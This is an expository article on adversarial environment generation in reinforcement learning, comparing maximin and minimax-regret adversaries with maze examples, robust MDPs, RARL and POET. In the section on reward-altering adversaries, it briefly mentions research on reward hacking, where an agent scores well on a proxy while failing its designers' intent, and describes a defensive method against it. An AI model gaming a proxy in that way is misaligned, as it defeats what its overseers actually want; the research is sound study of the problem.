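# Minimax formulations of adversarial environment generation for training agents

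## The game between an agent and the designer of its environments

In adversarial environment generation, a learning agent trains in environments that a second player, the adversary, picks or builds. The adversary's reward rises when the agent does badly, by one measure or another, and the agent's reward rises when it does well. This forms a minimax problem, in which one player minimises a quantity that the other maximises. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, and much of the work on it is called unsupervised environment design (UED), a name that comes from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020).

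A developer who wants a robot to pick objects out of a warehouse bin, an example from Dennis and colleagues, can write a simulator in which the objects may lie anywhere. Specifying how often each arrangement should appear in training is much harder, because nobody knows the real frequencies and the awkward pile-ups that matter most may be rare. In unsupervised environment design (UED), the developer specifies only the range of possible environments. An automatic procedure sets the distribution over them and changes it as the agent improves.

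### A maze with movable walls

A reinforcement learning agent acts, observes what happens, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings more reward. The standard example in this literature is a maze. Dennis and colleagues used a grid of 15 by 15 tiles with a wall around the edge, which leaves 169 tiles inside it. The agent starts on one of these tiles, the goal is on another, and walls fill some of the rest. At each step the agent can turn or move forward. Its policy, written π, is the rule that determines its next action, or the probability of each action, from what it has seen so far.

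Reward comes only at the goal, and it shrinks with delay: an agent that arrives at step M of a permitted T receives 1 − 0.9 × M/T. With a limit of 250 steps, arriving at step 25 pays 0.91, arriving at the last moment pays 0.1, and never arriving pays nothing. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the expected sum of its rewards with later ones discounted:

U(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r_t ]

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Dennis and colleagues set γ to 0.995, so the 0.91 that arrives at step 25 contributes about 0.80 to the return.

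The agent sees only a five-by-five patch of the maze's tiles and knows which way it is facing. Such partial observability is normal outside games like chess. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, which has cameras and sensors but no live picture of the entire city. Two corridors at opposite ends of the maze can look identical, so the agent needs memory to treat them differently. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a policy as a function of the whole history of observations and actions. In practice, the agent uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from step to step, instead of the full history.

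Formally, such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of the possible states, actions and observations; a rule for how states change in response to actions; a rule for what the agent observes in each state; the reward function; and the discount factor.

### Levels and the environment policy

An underspecified environment, or UPOMDP, is a POMDP with an added set Θ of free parameters, such as the positions of the walls, the start and the goal. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) likens it to a level editor in a video game. Setting every free parameter produces a level, θ, which is an ordinary POMDP that an agent can act in. The return of policy π on that level is U_θ(π).

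The set of possible levels is usually enormous. Placing an agent, a goal and up to 50 walls on 169 tiles gives more than 10^47 layouts, many of them with the goal sealed off. An agent can train on only a tiny fraction of these, so a person or an algorithm has to choose which ones to use.

Papers differ on what a level may control. In *TRACED* (2025), a level sets the starting state and how states change, while all levels share one reward function. In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), where language models write both environments and policies as Python code, a level can also alter rewards and observations. Dennis and colleagues allowed the parameters to change at every time step, so one setting of the environment was a sequence of values. This suits a simulated robot whose adversary pushes on its joints throughout the episode, but a single θ per episode is enough for a maze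 because its walls don't move.

The choice of levels can now depend on the agent. An environment policy is a function

Λ: Π → Δ(Θ)

where Π is the set of possible policies and Δ(Θ) the set of probability distributions over levels. Feed in the agent's current policy, and out comes a distribution of levels to train it on next. Suppose an agent has learned to turn right at every junction. One Λ might respond with more mazes that need a left turn. Training alternates between the two steps: Λ produces levels for the current policy, the agent trains on them, the policy changes, and Λ produces a new distribution.

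Domain randomisation, a common technique for transferring robots from simulation to the real world, is the simplest environment policy. It ignores its input and draws levels from one fixed distribution, often a uniform one, regardless of what the agent can do. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats it as the special case of a teacher whose payoff is the same for every level, which gives the teacher no reason to prefer one level over another. The teachers of interest have payoffs that depend on the outcome, and analysing them requires a little game theory.

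### The hidden-goal game

A game is zero-sum when whatever one player gains, the other loses. An example is a maze with a single fork, where the adversary hides the goal at the end of the left or right arm and the agent chooses an arm without seeing where the goal is. If the agent finds the goal, it scores 1 and the adversary scores -1. Otherwise, both score 0.

| Agent's return | Goal left | Goal right |
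|---|---|---|
| Agent goes left | 1 | 0 |
| Agent goes right | 0 | 1 |

A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as "always left". A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. This game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because in each of the four possible pairs one player gains by switching. If the agent goes left and the goal is on the left, the adversary does better by moving the goal to the right. The agent then does better by going right, which gives the adversary a reason to move the goal back, and then the agent does better by going left again.

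A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. If the agent goes left with probability p, its expected return is p when the goal is on the left and 1 − p when the goal is on the right. Its worst case is the smaller of these, which is largest at p = 0.5, where the agent's expected return is 0.5 wherever the goal is. Similarly, an adversary who hides the goal on the left half the time holds any agent to an expected return of 0.5. When the agent and the adversary each choose left half the time, neither can improve by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

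It helps to ask what moving first would cost. With pure strategies only, an agent that has to announce its choice gets 0, because the adversary puts the goal in the other arm. If the adversary has to announce first, the agent gets 1. Mixing closes this gap completely:

max over p of (min over q) = min over q of (max over p) = 0.5

where q is the probability of a goal on the left and the quantity inside the brackets is the agent's expected return. The minimax theorem states that the two sides agree in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. Their common value is the value of the game. The finiteness matters, and Beukman and colleagues, like Dennis and colleagues before them, restrict their proofs to finite problems.

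In environment design, a pure strategy for the adversary is a level, and a mixed strategy is a distribution over levels. A pure strategy for the agent is a deterministic policy. The agent can mix by randomising its actions during an episode or by drawing one policy from a set at the start of each episode, as in Sygkounas and colleagues' work.

The value is 0.5 only because the goal is hidden from the agent. If the agent could see down both arms, the single policy "go where the goal is" would earn 1 on either level, and the adversary could not lower that return. The game has an equilibrium, but naive training does not necessarily find it. If the agent goes left 60% of the time, the adversary's best reply is to put the goal on the right every time. An agent trained only on that level learns to go right, and the adversary then moves the goal to the left.

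### Decisions under ignorance

Decision theorists studied the same structure decades earlier, with nature as the adversary. In a decision under ignorance, a person knows what each option would yield in each state of the world but has no probabilities for the states. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compared the main rules for such decisions by the axioms they satisfy. Dennis and colleagues noticed that if policies are treated as options and levels as states, the existing ways of generating environments correspond to existing decision rules.

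An invented example shows how much the rules can differ. An agent can use one of three policies. *Wait* never moves, *Dash* runs straight for the goal and gets stuck at the first wall, and *Explore* searches methodically but is slower than *Dash* in the open. An agent that moves without reaching the goal receives a penalty of 0.1 for wasted energy. The four levels are two open rooms with the goal on different sides, a maze, and a room whose goal is walled off.

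| Policy | Open, goal left | Open, goal right | Maze | Goal walled off | Mean return | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Dash | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.45 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Explore | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.425 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, from 1774, treats all states as equally likely when there is no reason to think otherwise. The decision maker then chooses the option with the highest average payoff, which is *Dash*. Domain randomisation with uniformly sampled levels applies the same rule.

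Abraham Wald's maximin rule, set out in his 1950 book on statistical decisions, chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. The corresponding adversary picks the level that minimises the agent's return. Machine learning papers usually call this arrangement minimax, after what the adversary does to the agent, while "maximin" describes it from the agent's side. If the available levels include one where the goal is walled off, the adversary can always pick it, and no policy can achieve anything there.

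Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, from 1951, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between an option's outcome and the best that any available option would have achieved in the same state. *Dash* has no regret in the open rooms but a regret of 0.5 in the maze, while *Explore* never has a regret above 0.3, so the rule picks *Explore*. The adversary that corresponds to this rule picks levels where the agent's regret is high. Mixing helps here, as it did at the fork: an agent that uses *Dash* with probability 3/8 and *Explore* otherwise has a largest regret of about 0.19, whereas under maximin no mixture improves on *Wait*.

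The Laplace rule's verdict can depend on how states are divided, a well-known weakness that also applies to random levels. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) shows with a small table that splitting one state into two duplicates can reverse the verdict. The same reversal occurs in the maze table. If the two open rooms are counted as one level, since their returns are identical, the averages become 0.27 for *Dash* and 0.33 for *Explore*. Only the description of the levels has changed, so "uniformly random levels" has no meaning until someone decides how to describe a level. For example, drawing wall positions at random is very different from drawing path lengths at random.

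Dennis and colleagues tried two ways of letting an adversary build mazes. In the first, the adversary chose a tile for the agent, then the goal, then each of up to 50 walls. In the second, it went through all 169 tiles, choosing whether to place a wall, the agent, the goal or nothing on each. The second method could produce every maze the first could, and more, but the mazes solved in training had an average path length of only about 2, against about 15 with the first. Dennis and colleagues hypothesize that an untrained adversary making random choices with the second method mostly builds impossible mazes, so neither player gets a signal to learn from.

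Duplicating a state does not affect the other two rules, maximin and minimax regret, but this does not show that they are better. Gustafsson proves that no rule can have this property along with four others that seem equally hard to give up. Maximin fails one of the four because it can rank two options as equal even when one is never worse and sometimes better. Minimax regret fails that one too, and its ranking of two options can also change when a third becomes available. This matters for a learning agent because regret on a level depends on the best policy counted as available, so changing which policies count can change the regret of a policy that has stayed the same.

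### How much an environment policy can express

The match between rules and environment policies goes well beyond these three. Given any Λ, one can score a policy by its expected return on the levels that Λ assigns to it:

V(π) = E[ U_θ(π) ], with θ drawn from Λ(π)

and rank policies by score. With a uniform Λ the ranking is Laplace's, and with a Λ that always returns the policy's worst level it is maximin. Regret takes more care. Sending each policy to the level where its regret is largest does not work, because the score is still a return: in the table *Wait* would get 0 and *Dash* −0.1, although *Dash* has the smaller regret. Dennis and colleagues constructed a Λ for this case by blending the regret-maximising level with a baseline distribution, in proportions that depend on the policy.

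They then proved that, for finite problems and deterministic policies, an ordering of policies can be written as some environment policy exactly when it meets two weak conditions. First, the ordering must rank one policy above another if the first totally dominates the second, meaning that its return on its worst level is higher than the other's return on its best level. Second, the ordering must rank two policies as equal if both earn the same fixed return on every level.

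The reason is simple enough to see in the table. Λ may choose a different blend of levels for each policy, so it can give a policy any score between its worst return and its best. *Wait* is stuck at 0, *Dash* can score anything from −0.1 to 1, and *Explore* anything from −0.1 to 0.7. To reproduce the minimax regret ranking, give them 0, 0.3 and 0.6. An ordering fails only when it needs one policy above another and their ranges do not allow it. (There is an edge case that the two conditions miss. If one policy's returns run from 0 to 1 and another's from 1 to 2, an ordering that puts the first strictly on top breaks neither condition, yet no scores produce it.)

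The result concerns expressive power, and it is easy to obtain because Λ can assign different levels to each policy. Almost any attitude to uncertainty, even a bad one, can be turned into a way of generating levels. Choosing among these methods requires a separate argument about what the levels are for.

### Robustness and curriculum

One answer is worst-case robustness. The developer does not know which levels the agent will meet, and wants an assurance about the finished policy that holds for all of them. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states that an agent at a Nash equilibrium of the regret game can solve every solvable level, under certain conditions on the reward. The original version of this theorem, from Dennis and colleagues, also assumes that some single policy succeeds wherever success is possible, and the hidden-goal game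 has no such policy. Any such assurance also covers only levels within Θ. For example, a maze agent's guarantee over wall layouts does not extend to doors if the developer never made doors a free parameter.

The other answer is a curriculum, which concerns how the agent learns rather than which policy it should end up with. Scattering walls at random rarely produces a long winding corridor, so an agent that trains on random levels may never learn to follow one. An agent that starts on the hardest mazes may never reach a goal to learn from. Levels that adapt to the agent's ability could help it learn more with the same computation. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes UED as environments that adapt in this way and so induce an "autocurriculum".

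Most researchers want both a worst-case guarantee and a curriculum that helps the agent learn. Beukman and colleagues cite a bound on regret and an adaptive curriculum as attractions of minimax regret, and Sygkounas and colleagues combine increasingly hard environments with an equilibrium mixture of policies meant to protect the worst case. But a method can provide one without the other. At the equilibrium of the hidden-goal game, the agent has the best available guarantee but nothing further to learn, and the adversary can play optimally while presenting the same two levels over and over. Conversely, a teacher that favours levels the agent solves about half the time may greatly speed up learning without bounding worst-case performance. The usual experiment, which measures success on a few unseen mazes after training, can fail to test either property. An agent with a good average on those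 mazes may still fail on some of the other 10^47, and its final score does not show how quickly it learned.

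## Adversaries that minimise the agent's return

The most direct way to set up the game is to pay the adversary the negative of the agent's return. The agent then faces the problem

max over π of ( min over θ of U_θ(π) )

This formulation applies Wald's maximin rule to policies and levels. A solution guarantees the agent an expected return of at least the problem's value on every level in Θ. Operations researchers and control engineers sought such guarantees long before anyone generated environments to train agents, and they worked out when the guarantees can be computed.

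### Robust decision processes

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent sees the whole state, and a table gives the probability of each next state after each action. People usually estimate these probabilities from data, and a policy that is optimal for the estimates may do badly if they are wrong. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single table with an uncertainty set, a collection of tables that might be true. The goal is to find the policy with the highest return when an adversary picks the worst table in the set for that policy. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces such problems back to 1973. In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui made them practical by showing that dynamic programming can solve the problem if the adversary chooses the probabilities independently for each state-action pair.

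Dynamic programming computes the value of a state, v(s), from the values of the states that can follow it. The robust version adds a minimum:

v(s) = max over π(s) of ( min over P(s) of E[ r + γ v(s′) ] )

Here π(s) is the agent's distribution over actions in state s, P(s) the transition probabilities out of s, r the reward for the step and s′ the next state. A computer starts from any guess for v, evaluates the right-hand side at every state, and uses the results as the next guess. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error is below a tenth of its starting size after 22 sweeps.

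Working through the states one at a time is valid only if the adversary can choose separately for each state. This condition, called rectangularity, means that any allowed choice for one state can be combined with any allowed choice for another. Suppose a robot has to cross two rooms, and the adversary sets the friction of the floor, which must be the same in both. On a slippery floor, the robot gets through the first room half the time and the second room always. On a sticky floor, it's the other way round. The robot therefore succeeds half the time on either floor. A state-by-state calculation makes the first room slippery and the second sticky, which gives a success rate of a quarter, even though the uncertainty set doesn't include that combination.

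Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be as hard as deciding whether a network has a round trip through every point exactly once, a problem with no known fast general method. Grand-Clément gives a proof of this. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that only rectangular sets work with dynamic programming whatever the rewards are.

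The return an agent can guarantee also depends on whether the adversary chooses once or repeatedly. One of Grand-Clément's examples resembles a repeated version of the hidden-goal game. One action leads to a good room with reward 1, the other to a bad room with reward 0, and both rooms lead back to the start. The adversary decides which action leads to which room. If it decides only once, the agent can guess on the first trip and remember the answer. With γ = 0.9, this gives a return of about 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best policy without memory, which has to guess every time. If the adversary can swap the rooms before every trip, memory does not help, and no policy can guarantee more than 2.37. The robust equation above gives 2.37 in both cases, so it does not account for the better policy available when the adversary is fixed.

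In environment design, a level usually stays the same for a whole episode, and a single parameter, such as a friction coefficient, can affect every state in it. The agent also sees only part of the state, and there may be more than 10^47 levels. These properties make exact solutions difficult, so researchers instead trained the agent and the adversary against each other.

### An adversary that pushes

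Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya brought the worst-case objective into reinforcement learning in papers from 2001 and 2005. They borrowed from a branch of control theory that treats disturbances to a system as the actions of an opponent, and trained a "disturber" alongside the agent. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to deep neural networks. Its method, RARL, is based on the observation that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, the difference acts as a force on the robot's feet against the direction of motion. An agent that can cope with well-aimed pushes might therefore also cope with wrong masses and frictions, without anyone having to list every way the simulator could differ from reality.

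Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the agent plays batches of episodes and updates its policy to raise its return, while the adversary's policy stays frozen. In the second, the adversary updates its policy to lower the agent's return, while the agent's policy stays frozen. Both players see the state at every time step and act simultaneously. The agent moves its joints, and the adversary applies forces to chosen parts of the agent's body. The adversary can learn subtle tactics. For example, when a cart balancing a pole was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so that it would fall unless the cart sped up even more.

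Pinto and colleagues tested five simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. For each one they trained 50 policies from different random starts, and compared them with policies trained by the same learning algorithm without an adversary. The best policies earned the following rewards when nothing disturbed them:

| Training | Inverted pendulum | Half-cheetah | Swimmer | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
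| No adversary | 1000 | 5093 | 358 | 3614 | 5418 |
| RARL | 1000 | 5444 | 354 | 3590 | 5854 |

Training with the adversary improved performance by 7 to 8% on two robot bodies and reduced it by about 1% on two others. On average over the 50 starts, RARL did better on all four of the harder tasks. The most direct tests of robustness changed the robot's mass or the friction of the ground after training. RARL policies held up better than the others, although their adversary had only applied forces. Pinto and colleagues also froze the policies and trained new adversaries against them. RARL policies again did better, but this is weaker evidence because they had trained against adversaries of the same type.

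All of these results depend on limiting the adversary's force. With no force, RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning, and increasing the force concentrates training on worse outcomes. Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always stop the agent from doing its task.

### One impossible level

The problem is easiest to see in a maze. Take a set of levels on which no policy can score below 0, and add one more, θ₀, whose goal is walled off, so that it pays 0 to every policy. Then

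min over θ of U_θ(π) = 0 for every π

because every policy gets 0 on θ₀ and none gets less anywhere else. The best worst case is also 0, and every policy achieves it. An agent that solves every other maze and an agent that never moves are equally good by this measure.

Training doesn't break the tie, because θ₀ is a best reply to anything the agent does and the adversary can pick it every time. The agent then earns 0 whatever it tries, so nothing in its experience favours one action over another, and it learns nothing. Domain randomisation would rarely sample a single impossible maze among an astronomical number, but the adversary can use it for all of training.

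*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for a self-driving car. The adversary picks an extreme snowstorm and a starting speed at which any driver would lose grip, and the car never learns to drive in good weather. If failed attempts carry a penalty, the rule goes from ranking agents equally to favouring the agent that never moves, like *Wait* in the earlier table.

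A milder version of the problem remains when every level is solvable. Suppose that even a perfect policy can get a return of at most 0.1 on the longest maze. Then no policy's worst-case return can exceed 0.1. Among policies that reach 0.1 on that maze, the objective doesn't distinguish one that gets 0.9 in an empty room from one that wanders and gets 0.1 there.

Dennis and colleagues showed the collapse in an experiment with the MuJoCo hopper, a one-legged robot. Their adversary added torques to the robot's joints at every time step, and its only input was the time step number. The hopper first trained alone for 100 iterations. The adversary then joined at a tenth of the agent's strength, which rose to the agent's full strength over 300 iterations. After that, with no further constraint on the adversary, the agent's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. The resulting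 policy also did poorly on hoppers with altered mass and friction. When the adversary's payoff was regret instead, the task remained solvable and the agent became more robust.

The RARL hopper, which trained under a force limit, lost less than 1% of its undisturbed reward, so training can succeed against a return-minimising adversary at some strengths. The two experiments differ too much to compare more closely. For instance, one adversary pushed on the foot and the other twisted the joints. It is also unclear from the reward of zero whether the torques made hopping physically impossible or only too hard for this agent to relearn.

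### Restraining the adversary

The simplest remedy is to limit the adversary. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* bounds the force it applies, and *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the more general practice of letting the adversary change the environment only within a set distance of the original. If the chosen distance is too small, the agent gains little robustness, and if it is too large, training collapses as it did on the hopper. Other methods adjust the adversary's strength during training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) regularises the adversary so that environments become harder gradually. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) gives both players a bonus for acting more randomly, which makes the game easier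 to optimise.

Limiting the adversary's strength is only a rough substitute for ruling out impossible levels. In a maze, a path-finding algorithm can easily check whether a route to the goal exists, but no comparable check exists for a robot on rough ground. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) therefore builds feasibility into the game, so that the agent learns to be robust only to levels where adequate performance is possible. The method searches for hard levels at random instead of training the adversary to find them, which the paper describes as a likely limitation when levels have many parameters.

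So and colleagues train a classifier alongside the agent to estimate which conditions are feasible. If the dynamics are deterministic, one safe run proves that a condition is feasible, but a crash proves very little, since a better policy might have avoided it. The classifier therefore learns from both kinds of run but gives extra weight to the safe ones. The adversary picks the worst condition it can find among those the classifier accepts. The agent also trains on some rejected conditions, in case it has become good enough to survive them.

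Across MuJoCo tasks, this method covered over 50% more of the challenging starting conditions than the best existing method. The comparison included RARL and several unsupervised environment design methods. Coverage fell a lot when So and colleagues removed the training on rejected conditions. They counted a condition as feasible only if at least one method survived it, so their safety rates leave out any condition that every method failed. They have not yet extended the approach to environments with random dynamics, where a single safe run may just be luck.

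POET instead keeps a population of environments and limits their difficulty. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), two-legged walkers learn to cross obstacle courses, and each course has its own agent. As *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) describes the procedure, the algorithm periodically creates new courses from those whose agents score above a threshold. It keeps a new course only if the score of the agent paired with it falls between a lower and an upper limit, which excludes impossible and trivial courses. If an agent does better on another course than that course's own agent, a copy of it replaces that course's agent.

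Each of three POET runs kept 20 courses active and lasted up to 25,200 iterations. POET created and solved courses far harder than a direct curriculum could solve by building up to the same courses step by step. The direct curriculum often matched POET only at the lowest of the difficulty levels compared. However, POET produces a collection of agents fitted to their own courses, without a worst-case guarantee for any single policy.

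Dennis and colleagues object that POET needs hand-set thresholds and wastes computation by testing every agent on many new courses and then discarding courses. They describe POET as a population of return-minimising adversaries, which is only loosely accurate because POET mutates courses and favours novel ones instead of searching for the lowest return. Their approximation of POET, with three agents and three adversaries, did about as badly in mazes as a single return-minimising adversary. But it lacked the difficulty limits that POET uses to keep out impossible levels, so the result is weak evidence about POET itself.

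### When the lowest return is the right target

Regret needs no thresholds or feasibility classifier to deal with a walled-off maze, because an agent has no regret where no policy could have done better. This advantage disappears in problems where the best achievable return is the same number c on every level. Regret is then c − U_θ(π), so the level with the lowest return also has the highest regret. The driving problem above has this form once the impossible conditions are removed, because the best outcome is always to avoid a crash.

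When the best returns differ, the choice depends on how harmful a low score is. Suppose a drone must fly an easy route and a hard one, where the best possible scores are 1.0 and 0.35. Policy A scores 0.6 on the easy route and 0.3 on the hard one, while policy B scores 0.9 and 0.1. B is better under minimax regret because its largest regret is 0.25, compared with 0.4 for A. But if any score below 0.2 means the drone has run out of power over the sea, its owner should choose A.

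Several methods from 2026 still train the adversary to minimise the agent's return, including COvolve, in which language models write the environments. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) trains simulated robots against an adversary, much as RARL does. The final test freezes the agent and continues training an adversary against it, so the agent is scored against an opponent fitted to its weaknesses. The method's robustness improved noticeably faster in the first 50 to 80 iterations of training.

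In other recent work, the adversary changes the reward function but not the environment's physics. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in grid-world experiments, a sizeable share of such an adversary's changes altered the rewards without altering the ranking of policies. Removing these changes substantially raised the worst-case return. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies the same objective to reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a proxy for what its designers want but fails to do what they want. The agent maximises its worst-case return over the rewards the designers might have meant, given that these correlate with the proxy. This method had the highest expected worst-case return of those compared and stayed competitive on the true reward. A variant that assumed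 the reward to be linear in known features did worse when the test used features absent from training.

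## Minimax regret as the objective

Regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best return that any policy could get on the same level:

Regret_θ(π) = U_θ(π*_θ) − U_θ(π)

Here π*_θ is an optimal policy for level θ, and every level has its own. In a maze, it walks the shortest path to the goal from the very first step, as if it had a map. If the adversary's payoff is regret and the agent's is the negative of regret, the agent's policy at a Nash equilibrium belongs to the minimax regret set

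Π_MMR = argmin over π of ( max over θ of Regret_θ(π) )

where argmin stands for all the policies that reach the smallest value. Call that value v. A policy in this set gets within v of the best possible return on every level in Θ.

Using regret as the objective changes how the adversary ranks levels but hardly changes the agent's task. The best possible return on any one level is constant, so the agent reduces its regret there by raising its return.

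Because regret compares returns within a level, it is unaffected by a penalty that every policy incurs equally. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, consider this an advantage in energy planning, where a decision about generating capacity should not depend on the unrelated cost of a hydrogen network. However, multiplying all the rewards on one level by ten also multiplies its regret by ten, so the designer needs a common scale for the rewards on different levels. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, reach the related conclusion that the axioms behind minimax regret no longer single it out if the payoffs possible in some states never overlap with those possible in others.

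### Why impossible and mastered levels score zero

The maze reward from earlier, 1 − 0.9 × M/T for arriving at step M, shows how the adversary ranks levels. The table sets T to the 250-step limit and omits discounting.

| Level | Best return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25-step maze, agent takes the shortest path | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 25-step maze, agent takes 100 steps | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
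| 50-step maze, agent fails | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 200-step maze, agent fails | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |

The walled-off maze has zero regret because no policy could have done better, and the mastered maze has zero regret because the agent already does as well as possible. An adversary that minimises return could equally pick any of the three levels where the agent gets 0, while one that maximises regret picks the 50-step maze.

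Dennis and colleagues use this to explain why regret might produce a curriculum. If the reward includes a bonus for speed, an easy level allows a higher maximum return than a hard one. Among levels that the agent fails completely, the easiest therefore has the most regret. Discounting has the same effect. With γ = 0.995, the regrets of the two failed mazes become 0.64 and 0.10. Without either a bonus or discounting, both would be 1, and maximizing regret would not lead the adversary to start with the shorter maze.

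"Easy" here means a short path, though, and a short path with a misleading turn may be harder to learn than a long corridor. A steep speed bonus can also keep the adversary generating levels that the agent already solves. An agent that took 110 steps through the 25-step maze would have a regret of 0.31, which is higher than its regret for failing the 200-step maze.

### A guarantee of success

Dennis and colleagues proved that, under three conditions, a minimax regret agent succeeds on every level where success is possible, which is a stronger guarantee than a bound on regret.

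1. Every achievable return is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, and every success is higher than every failure.
2. The spread within each class is smaller than the gap between them. That is, S_max − S_min and F_max − F_min are both less than S_min − F_max.
3. Some single policy succeeds on every level where any policy succeeds.

The conclusion is that every policy selected by minimax regret also succeeds on all those levels.

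To prove it, let C be the gap, S_min − F_max, and let π* be a policy described by premise 3. On a solvable level, π* and the level's optimal policy both succeed, so their returns differ by at most S_max − S_min, which is less than C. On an unsolvable level, both fail, so their returns differ by at most F_max − F_min, which is less than C. The largest regret of π* is therefore below C. A minimax regret policy can't have a larger maximum regret than π*, so its regret is always below C too. But a policy that fails on a solvable level gets at most F_max where at least S_min was possible, so its regret there is at least C, and it can't be a minimax regret policy.

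The standard maze reward violates premise 2. Successful episodes earn between 0.1 and almost 1, a spread of about 0.9, while the worst success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. The conclusion can also fail. Suppose the agent can choose only between a careful policy and a hasty one. When the goal is 5 steps away, the hasty policy arrives at step 5 and the careful one at step 150, for returns of 0.98 and 0.46. In a maze whose shortest path is 200 steps, the careful policy takes that path and gets 0.28, while the hasty one never arrives and gets 0. The largest regret is 0.52 for the careful policy and 0.28 for the hasty one, so minimax regret selects the hasty policy even though it never reaches the goal in the second maze.

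A smaller speed bonus fixes this. With a reward of 1 − c × M/T, the spread is just under c and the gap is 1 − c, so any c up to one half satisfies the premise. Discounting must also be mild. At γ = 0.995, a reward of 1 at step 250 adds only 0.29 to the return, so the gap is 0.29 and the spread is about 0.71 even without a speed bonus.

### Where maximin and averaging fail

Dennis and colleagues use two small payoff tables to show that neither maximin nor averaging gives the same guarantee. In both tables, returns from 75 to 100 count as success and returns from −1 to 0 count as failure. The gap of 75 between the two ranges is well above the spread within each, which is 25 for success and 1 for failure.

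| Policy | θ₁ | θ₂ | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| π_B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Success is possible only on θ₁. Maximin picks π_A, which avoids a loss of 1 on the unsolvable level but gives up 100 on θ₁. Minimax regret picks π_B.

With five levels and six policies, it is averaging that goes wrong:

| Policy | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₃ | θ₄ | θ₅ | Mean return | Largest regret |
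|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_A | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| π_B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| π_C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| π_D | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| π_E | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| π_F | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

Only π_A succeeds on every level, but its average return under uniform weights is 75, against 80 for the others. No other weighting would favor π_A, because the expected returns of the other five policies average 80 under any distribution over levels, so at least one of them gets 80 or more. If the agent has to pick a single one of the six policies, minimax regret selects π_A, whose largest regret is 25, against 100 for the others. Maximin also selects π_A here, but minimax regret is the only one of the three rules that selects the right policy in both tables.

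### Mixed policies break the guarantee

Dennis and colleagues compare only the six individual policies, and the following calculation is not in their paper. Suppose the agent draws one of π_B to π_F with equal probability at the start of each episode. On every level, four of these policies earn 100 and one earns 0, so the expected return is 80 and the expected regret is 20, which is lower than π_A's 25. But the agent fails one time in five on every level, while π_A never fails.

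No other mixture does as well. If the adversary draws levels uniformly, no policy has an expected return above 80, so the agent's expected regret is at least 20. Any weight on π_A raises the average regret above 20, and uneven weights on the other five policies raise the regret above 20 on at least one level. So at equilibrium the agent never uses the one policy that always succeeds. The two-level table has a milder version of this problem. Its best mixture uses π_A once in 101 episodes, which lowers the largest regret from 1 to 0.99 but makes the agent fail on θ₁ about 1% of the time.

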